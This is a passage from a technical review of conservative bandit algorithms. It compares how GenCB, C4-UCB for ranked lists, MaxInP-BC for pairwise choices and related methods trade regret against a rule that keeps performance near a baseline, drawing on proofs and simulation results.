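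*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* drops the margin because it applies the rule to the rewards the learner actually receives. Its algorithm, GenCB, can turn any standard bandit algorithm into a conservative one. GenCB lets the standard algorithm choose whenever the total reward so far would stay above the floor even if the next reward were zero.

In the example with a default reward of 0.5, GenCB also plays the default nine times before its first test. If that test earns a reward of 1, GenCB counts it in full and can test again in rounds 11 and 12, even if round 11 earns nothing, while Conservative UCB would go back to the default for nine rounds. If the first test earns nothing, both algorithms need nine more default rounds.

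GenCB never violates its safety constraint, and the expected regret that the constraint adds doesn't grow with the length of the run. In the paper's 2020 simulations, with 24 to 144 alternatives and tolerances of 5% to 15%, GenCB had clearly lower regret than Conservative UCB because it played the default less often. Its additional regret compared with ordinary UCB stayed constant as the runs went on.

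The guarantee holds only if the default earns a known amount in every round, or an amount within a known range above zero. A bank deposit qualifies, but a web page that some visitors leave without clicking does not. A pessimistic estimate is still useful in such cases, and Deb and colleagues use one for pairwise choices.

### Does the rule allow endless losses?

In *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) object that a rule based on a fraction of the default's reward allows regret to grow linearly. The rule does allow this. In the original example, a learner could follow the rule and still earn only 0.45 in every round, which is 0.15 less than the best action earns. Over a million rounds, its regret would reach 150,000.

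Conservative UCB would lose about 770 over the same million rounds, by the same calculation as before. Its regret bound also rules out linear growth, because the algorithm is designed to maximise reward and uses the safety rule only to decide when a test is allowed. The objection would also apply to the stricter rule that Hu and colleagues prefer, which allows almost no loss compared with the baseline, because always playing the baseline satisfies that rule too. Any safety rule of this kind therefore needs a separate regret guarantee.

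The objection matters more if learning fails, for example because rewards change in ways that violate the algorithm's assumptions. The safety rule is then the only protection, and a 10% tolerance allows a permanent loss of 10%. A company that can't accept this needs a limit on the total loss, but such a limit can make learning much slower.

### Why a fixed allowance costs so much more

How much a fixed allowance slows learning depends on what the learner observes. With full information, the learner sees after each round what every action would have earned. An investor, for example, can look up a stock's price without buying it. The learner can therefore follow the baseline while it gathers evidence about the alternatives, and it loses nothing by testing them.

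Hu and colleagues propose an algorithm for this setting called COMPASS-Hedge. It starts with a small weight on a learning algorithm and the rest on the baseline, and increases the learner's weight only when the baseline has clearly fallen behind. Its loss compared with the baseline grows at most like (log n)², while its worst-case regret is still of order √n, up to logarithmic factors. In a test on daily S&P 500 data from 2015 to 2024, it stayed close to an index fund and also closely tracked NVIDIA, the best single stock in hindsight. Standard learning algorithms fell well behind both.

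With bandit feedback, the learner sees only the reward of the action it chose, so every test may use up part of the allowed loss. *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) explains, citing an earlier proof by Tor Lattimore, that a learner has to play a single default action almost all the time if its loss relative to that action is to stay constant. It then gets too little information to notice when another action is better, so its worst-case regret is linear.

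*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* gives a version with explicit numbers for two actions. The default always earns the same amount, and the alternative is either slightly better or slightly worse. Suppose a learner never loses more than B in expectation when the alternative is worse, where B is at least 1 and less than √n/30. There is then a problem with a better alternative on which its regret is at least

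n/(330B)

With B = 10, this is about 300 over a million rounds and 300,000 over a billion. As the gap between the two actions shrinks, the learner needs more tests to tell which is better, and a fixed allowance eventually permits too few.

A percentage tolerance avoids this problem because the allowance grows with every round. In the example, a 10% tolerance allows a total loss of 50,000 over a million rounds, far more than Conservative UCB needs. Wu and colleagues note that if the tolerance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the total allowance stays constant and the problem becomes "trivially hard".

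Both papers that prove guarantees for a fixed allowance with bandit feedback avoid the impossibility result by using a baseline that already explores. In *Prudent-Banker*, the baseline must choose every action with at least some small probability, so the learner learns about the alternatives even while it follows the baseline. The regret bound is inversely proportional to the square root of this minimum probability, so a minimum of 1% multiplies the bound by 10.

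This also moves part of the loss into the baseline. If the default in the example gave 1% of its rounds to each of the four alternatives, it would earn 0.498 per round instead of 0.5. Over a million rounds, it would earn 2,000 less than the original default, a loss that the safety guarantee doesn't include.

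## Does an average-loss rule work for ranked lists and for pairwise choices?

The safety constraint slows Conservative UCB's learning more as the number of alternatives grows, because the algorithm treats each one as a separate action. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders. With a 10% tolerance, the algorithm shows the default list nine times before each early test, so it would need about 36 million searches to try every order once. Li and colleagues left conservative bandits out of their BubbleRank experiments because the existing algorithms work only with a small number of actions.

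No algorithm could solve this problem if the rewards of different orders were unrelated. Suppose the default earns 0.5 per round and the tolerance is 10%. With this many alternatives, Wu and colleagues' lower bound implies a safety cost of at least 1.4 million on some problem, in any run long enough for the theorem to apply. The bound lets each action's reward vary independently, but different orders of the same items are closely related. In the position-based model, ten attraction probabilities and ten examination probabilities determine the expected clicks on all 3,628,800 orders. A learner with good estimates of these 20 numbers can predict whether a list is safe before displaying it.

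### Sharing evidence between lists

Features can reduce the number of unknowns further. Kazerouni and colleagues assume that an action's expected reward is a weighted sum of d known features. They prove that their algorithm, CLUCB, uses the baseline in at most order d² rounds, up to logarithmic factors, even with infinitely many actions.

CLUCB chooses one action at a time. *Contextual Combinatorial Conservative Bandits* (Zhang, Li and Liu, 2019) extends the idea to sets of items. The learner observes a reward for each displayed item, calculates a confidence interval for each item's value, and combines the lower ends of these intervals into a pessimistic value for the set. This works for any set reward that never falls when an item gets better and that changes only gradually with the items' values. The regret is of order d² + d√n over n rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

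Users of a ranked list may stop before they reach the end, so the learner doesn't always get feedback on every item. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Contextual Combinatorial Cascading Bandit*, handle this by adding the cascade model's top-down reading. Their algorithm, C4-UCB, has a trusted baseline list with a known expected reward. Each round goes as follows:

1. C4-UCB uses past clicks to estimate how much each feature adds to an item's attraction probability.
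2. It calculates an optimistic and a pessimistic attraction probability for every available item.
3. It builds the list that would earn the most if all the optimistic values were correct.
4. It adds up the pessimistic values of this list and all earlier test lists, and the known reward from earlier displays of the baseline list.
5. If the total reaches the cumulative floor, it shows the new list and learns from the items that the user examined. Otherwise, it shows the baseline list.

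In the fourth step, C4-UCB recalculates the value of old test lists using its latest estimates. A click on one item can therefore raise the credit for many earlier lists, including some that did not contain it.

### A constant cost that can be enormous

The regret bound has two parts:

regret after n rounds ≤ order of d√(nK) · log n / p + Δ · (number of baseline displays)

Here K is the number of positions, p is the smallest chance that a user examines an entire list, and Δ is the largest gap between the best list and the baseline. The first part is the bound for the same learner without a safety rule. The number of baseline displays is at most of order

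K²d⁴ / (p⁴ · εμ₀ · (εμ₀ + Δ_min)³)

where ε is the tolerance, μ₀ is the baseline's expected reward and Δ_min is the smallest gap between the best list and the baseline. The run length n does not appear, so safety adds only a constant. This also holds if the learner has to estimate the baseline's reward. In the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, the safety cost could keep growing in that case. Wang and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that attraction probabilities can't exceed 1, which limits how far the baseline's estimate can be off.

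The constant depends heavily on p. If each of the first three items in a list of four appeals to half of users, only one user in eight reaches the last item, so p is 1/8 and the factor 1/p⁴ is 4,096. Even if every user read every list to the end, the full formula would allow about 6 trillion baseline displays in Wang and colleagues' simulations with a 20% tolerance, while the simulated learner needed 18,005.

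In those simulations, the learner chose up to four of 200 items in each of 40,000 rounds, with new items every time. More than 1.5 billion lists of four were possible, but the learner had to estimate only 20 feature weights. The baseline list got a click from 70% of users.

| Tolerance | Test lists | Baseline displays |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 39,600 |
| 10% | about 4,500 | about 35,500 |
| 20% | 21,995 | 18,005 |
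| 50% | 35,999 | 4,001 |
| 80% | 39,252 | 748 |

With a 1% tolerance, the learner tested exactly one list per hundred rounds. That is the most the constraint allows if the learner assumes that every test might earn nothing, so the evidence from its 400 tests had not yet changed how often it tested. With tolerances of 1% and 10%, average regret per round had not started to fall by the end of the run.

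Most of this caution was probably unnecessary. If the simulated items' random features were as likely to raise attraction as to lower it, their attraction probabilities were centred on about 0.5. A list of four random items would then get a click about 94% of the time, far more often than the baseline list, so even a learner that chose at random would easily have satisfied the safety rule. C4-UCB kept returning to the worse baseline because it could not yet prove that other lists were better.

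The fallback also slows learning directly, because C4-UCB does not update its estimates after showing the baseline list. When Wang and colleagues raised this list's click rate from 20% to 95%, the number of tests fell from 27,653 to 19,539. Regret also fell, because each display of a better baseline adds less regret.

Wang and colleagues' simulations did not test how well the learner orders a list. They counted clicks equally in all positions, so under the cascade model the learner only had to choose good items. The theory also covers the case where lower positions count for less and order matters. The simulations used only artificial data, in which attraction depended on the features exactly as the algorithm assumed, whereas BubbleRank's per-list guarantee requires no features.

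### What a choice between two items leaves out

Clicks at least show how often users like an item. The dueling bandits that Deb and colleagues study learn only which of two items a user prefers. The items have known features, as films or answers from a chatbot do. Deb and colleagues assume that each item has a hidden utility and that

P(user prefers x to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(utility of y − utility of x))

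In pairwise choices, how often users prefer one item to another depends only on the difference between the items' utilities. Suppose the baseline item has a utility of 1.0 and another item has 0.8. Users prefer the baseline 55% of the time, and showing the other item loses 20% of the baseline's utility. If every utility were 9 points higher, users would make the same choices, but the loss would be only 2%. No number of comparisons can distinguish these cases, so comparisons alone cannot show whether a learner has stayed within a 10% tolerance on utility.

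Giving the learner the baseline's exact utility doesn't automatically solve this. Deb and colleagues take CLUCB's safety test, which adds up pessimistic values for the learner's choices, and apply it unchanged to estimates from comparisons. They construct a problem on which it fails.

With a 10% tolerance, each item in the example has a utility of 0.5 + 0.225u, where u is a random number between 0 and 1. Two items are available in each round, and the baseline is always the worse one, so every choice is safe. Comparisons help the learner estimate the 0.225, but the 0.5 cancels out because both items share it. The learner can never rule out that this shared part is zero, so the test counts at most 0.225 for a pair, which is below the safety floor of at least 0.45 per round.

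To make up the difference, the learner has to show the baseline in at least 45% of rounds, however long the run is. With high probability, its regret in a long run is at least about 1,400 for every million rounds. A small change to the test would fix this example. If the learner estimated how much better or worse each choice is than the baseline, the shared part would cancel out. Deb and colleagues therefore show only that the test can't be copied unchanged. A safety rule based on utilities may still be possible if the baseline's utility is known.

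### Scoring items against the best one

Their own solution does not need absolute utilities. An item's score is the chance that a user would prefer it to the best available item. The best item scores 1/2, since a user shown two copies of it is equally likely to pick either, and every worse item scores less. Adding the same amount to every utility leaves the scores unchanged. After every round, the displayed pairs must satisfy

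Σ (higher of the two scores) ≥ (1 − ε) · Σ (baseline's score)

The rule scores each pair by its better item, so one good item is enough to make a pair safe. Suppose the baseline's utility is 0.4 below the best item's, which gives it a score of 0.401. With a 10% tolerance, the floor is 0.361 per round. A pair containing the best item and one with utility 3 lower scores 0.5. A pair whose items are both 0.5 below the best scores 0.378. Regret depends on the average utility of the two items, so the first pair has three times the regret of the second, yet it adds more than eight times as much to the safety budget.

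This is reasonable if users can easily ignore the bad option, as when they choose between two film posters. It protects them less if they have to read two long answers before choosing.

Using the better item also makes a more useful fallback possible, because any pair that includes the baseline is at least as safe as the baseline alone. When the learner is too uncertain to pass the safety test, it can pair the baseline with an item chosen for the information it will provide. Showing the baseline against itself is also safe, but the learner gets no information because the user picks each copy half the time, whatever its utility is.

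The algorithm for utilities that are weighted sums of features, MaxInP-BC, works as follows:

1. It estimates the weights from past comparisons and discards every item that is clearly worse than another.
2. From the remaining items, it proposes the pair whose difference in utility is most uncertain.
3. It calculates a limit, c, on how far any remaining item can be below the best one. The better item in the pair then scores at least 1/2 − c/4.
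4. If the safety budget would stay at or above zero with this pessimistic score, it shows the pair.
5. Otherwise, it shows the baseline with the remaining item whose difference from the baseline is most uncertain.

In the example, a limit of c = 1 guarantees a score of only 0.25, so showing the proposed pair could use up 0.111 of the budget. Each fallback adds 0.040, so the learner needs three fallbacks to save enough to show the pair once. If c is below about 0.55, the learner can show its proposed pairs without any saved budget.

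The learner continues to reduce c during fallbacks. If the comparison between two items is very uncertain, the comparison between at least one of them and the baseline must also be uncertain. The best fallback pair therefore always has at least half the uncertainty of the pair it replaces. C4-UCB has no such guarantee because it does not use the clicks on its baseline list.

### What the safety rule adds

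With high probability, MaxInP-BC satisfies the rule after every round, and its regret is at most of order

d√n/κ + Δd²/(κ²ε²s²)

up to logarithmic factors. Here Δ is the most by which the baseline's utility can fall below the best item's, and s is the baseline's lowest possible score. The constant κ is the smallest slope of the preference curve over the possible utility differences. The first term grows with d and n in the same way as the regret of MaxInP, the unconstrained version of the algorithm. The second is the cost of safety, which does not grow with the length of the run.

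Halving the tolerance ε multiplies the safety term by four, compared with two for Conservative UCB. The term is also large when some items almost always beat others, because another win then reveals little about how much better they are. If utilities can differ by up to 4 points instead of 1, the factor 1/κ² alone is about 120 times as large.

The basic version of MaxInP-BC needs the baseline's score in every round, which a site may not have. Deb and colleagues show that knowing a limit on the baseline's shortfall is enough. The learner then uses the highest possible baseline score when deciding whether to run a test and the lowest when crediting a fallback. The regret bound stays the same.

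A second algorithm, BTIGW-BC, allows utility to depend on the features in more complicated ways and relies on a prediction method whose errors on past comparisons have a known limit. But accurate predictions for the displayed pairs do not guarantee accurate scores. If a learner keeps showing two equally good items, the results fit a model in which both score 0.40 just as well as one in which both score 0.25. With a baseline score of 0.40 and a tolerance of 25%, the pair is safe under the first model and unsafe under the second.

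BTIGW-BC avoids this problem by limiting its total regret instead of relying on the predicted scores. It chooses items at random, favouring those with high predicted utility, and tests a new pair only if its saved credits cover the most that its choices could have lost. Otherwise, it pairs the baseline with an item drawn in the same way. The regret added by the safety constraint stays constant if the learner chooses from a finite set of utility functions. For richer sets, the proven bound on this added regret can grow with the length of the run, though more slowly than the length itself.

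### Results over 10,000 rounds

Deb and colleagues tested both algorithms on 50 artificial problems of each kind.

| | Linear utilities | General utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 | 5 |
| Items per round | 50 | 40 |
| Tolerance | 5% | 2% |
| Items better than the baseline | 14% | 10% |
| Safe learner's regret, relative to the unconstrained learner's | 1.39 times | 2.69 times |
| Fixed baseline's regret, relative to the safe learner's | 3.5 times | 2.47 times |
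| Unconstrained learner below the safety limit | first 100 rounds or so | first 190 rounds or so |

The unconstrained learners broke the rule for only 1% to 2% of the run, while the safe learners had 39% and 169% more regret. In the general case, total regret was about 465 for the unconstrained learner, 1,250 for the safe one and 3,090 for the fixed baseline. Whether safety justifies the extra regret depends on how much harm the first 100 or 200 users would suffer, which the experiment does not measure.

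The constraint hurt performance more in the general case, but the more complicated utilities may not be the reason, because the tolerance was also stricter. When Deb and colleagues raised the tolerance to 5% or more, or offered only ten items per round, BTIGW-BC did at least as well as its unconstrained counterpart.

Both safe learners were also more cautious than the rule required. In the linear case, the average safety ratio stayed well above its limit. In the general case, the ratio never fell below 1.014, so on average the learner stayed ahead of the baseline and used none of its 2% allowance. A less cautious algorithm might satisfy the same rule with lower regret.

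The versions analyzed in the proofs would be far more cautious still. Deb and colleagues tuned the algorithms' constants on separate problems, and the tuned confidence margin for MaxInP-BC was only 5% of the one in the proof. The bound on the number of fallbacks grows with the square of this margin, so restoring the full margin could make the bound about 400 times as large. The safety guarantee does not cover the tuned versions, so the only evidence that they are safe is that they had no violations in the experiments.

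Deb and colleagues prove no lower bound, so they leave open how much the safety constraint must slow learning. They also leave feedback on more than two items to future work. Extending their rule to ranked lists would require a different way of scoring what users see. If a list of ten counted as safe whenever its best item was good enough, all 3,628,800 orders of the same items would be equally safe, including those with the best item at the bottom.
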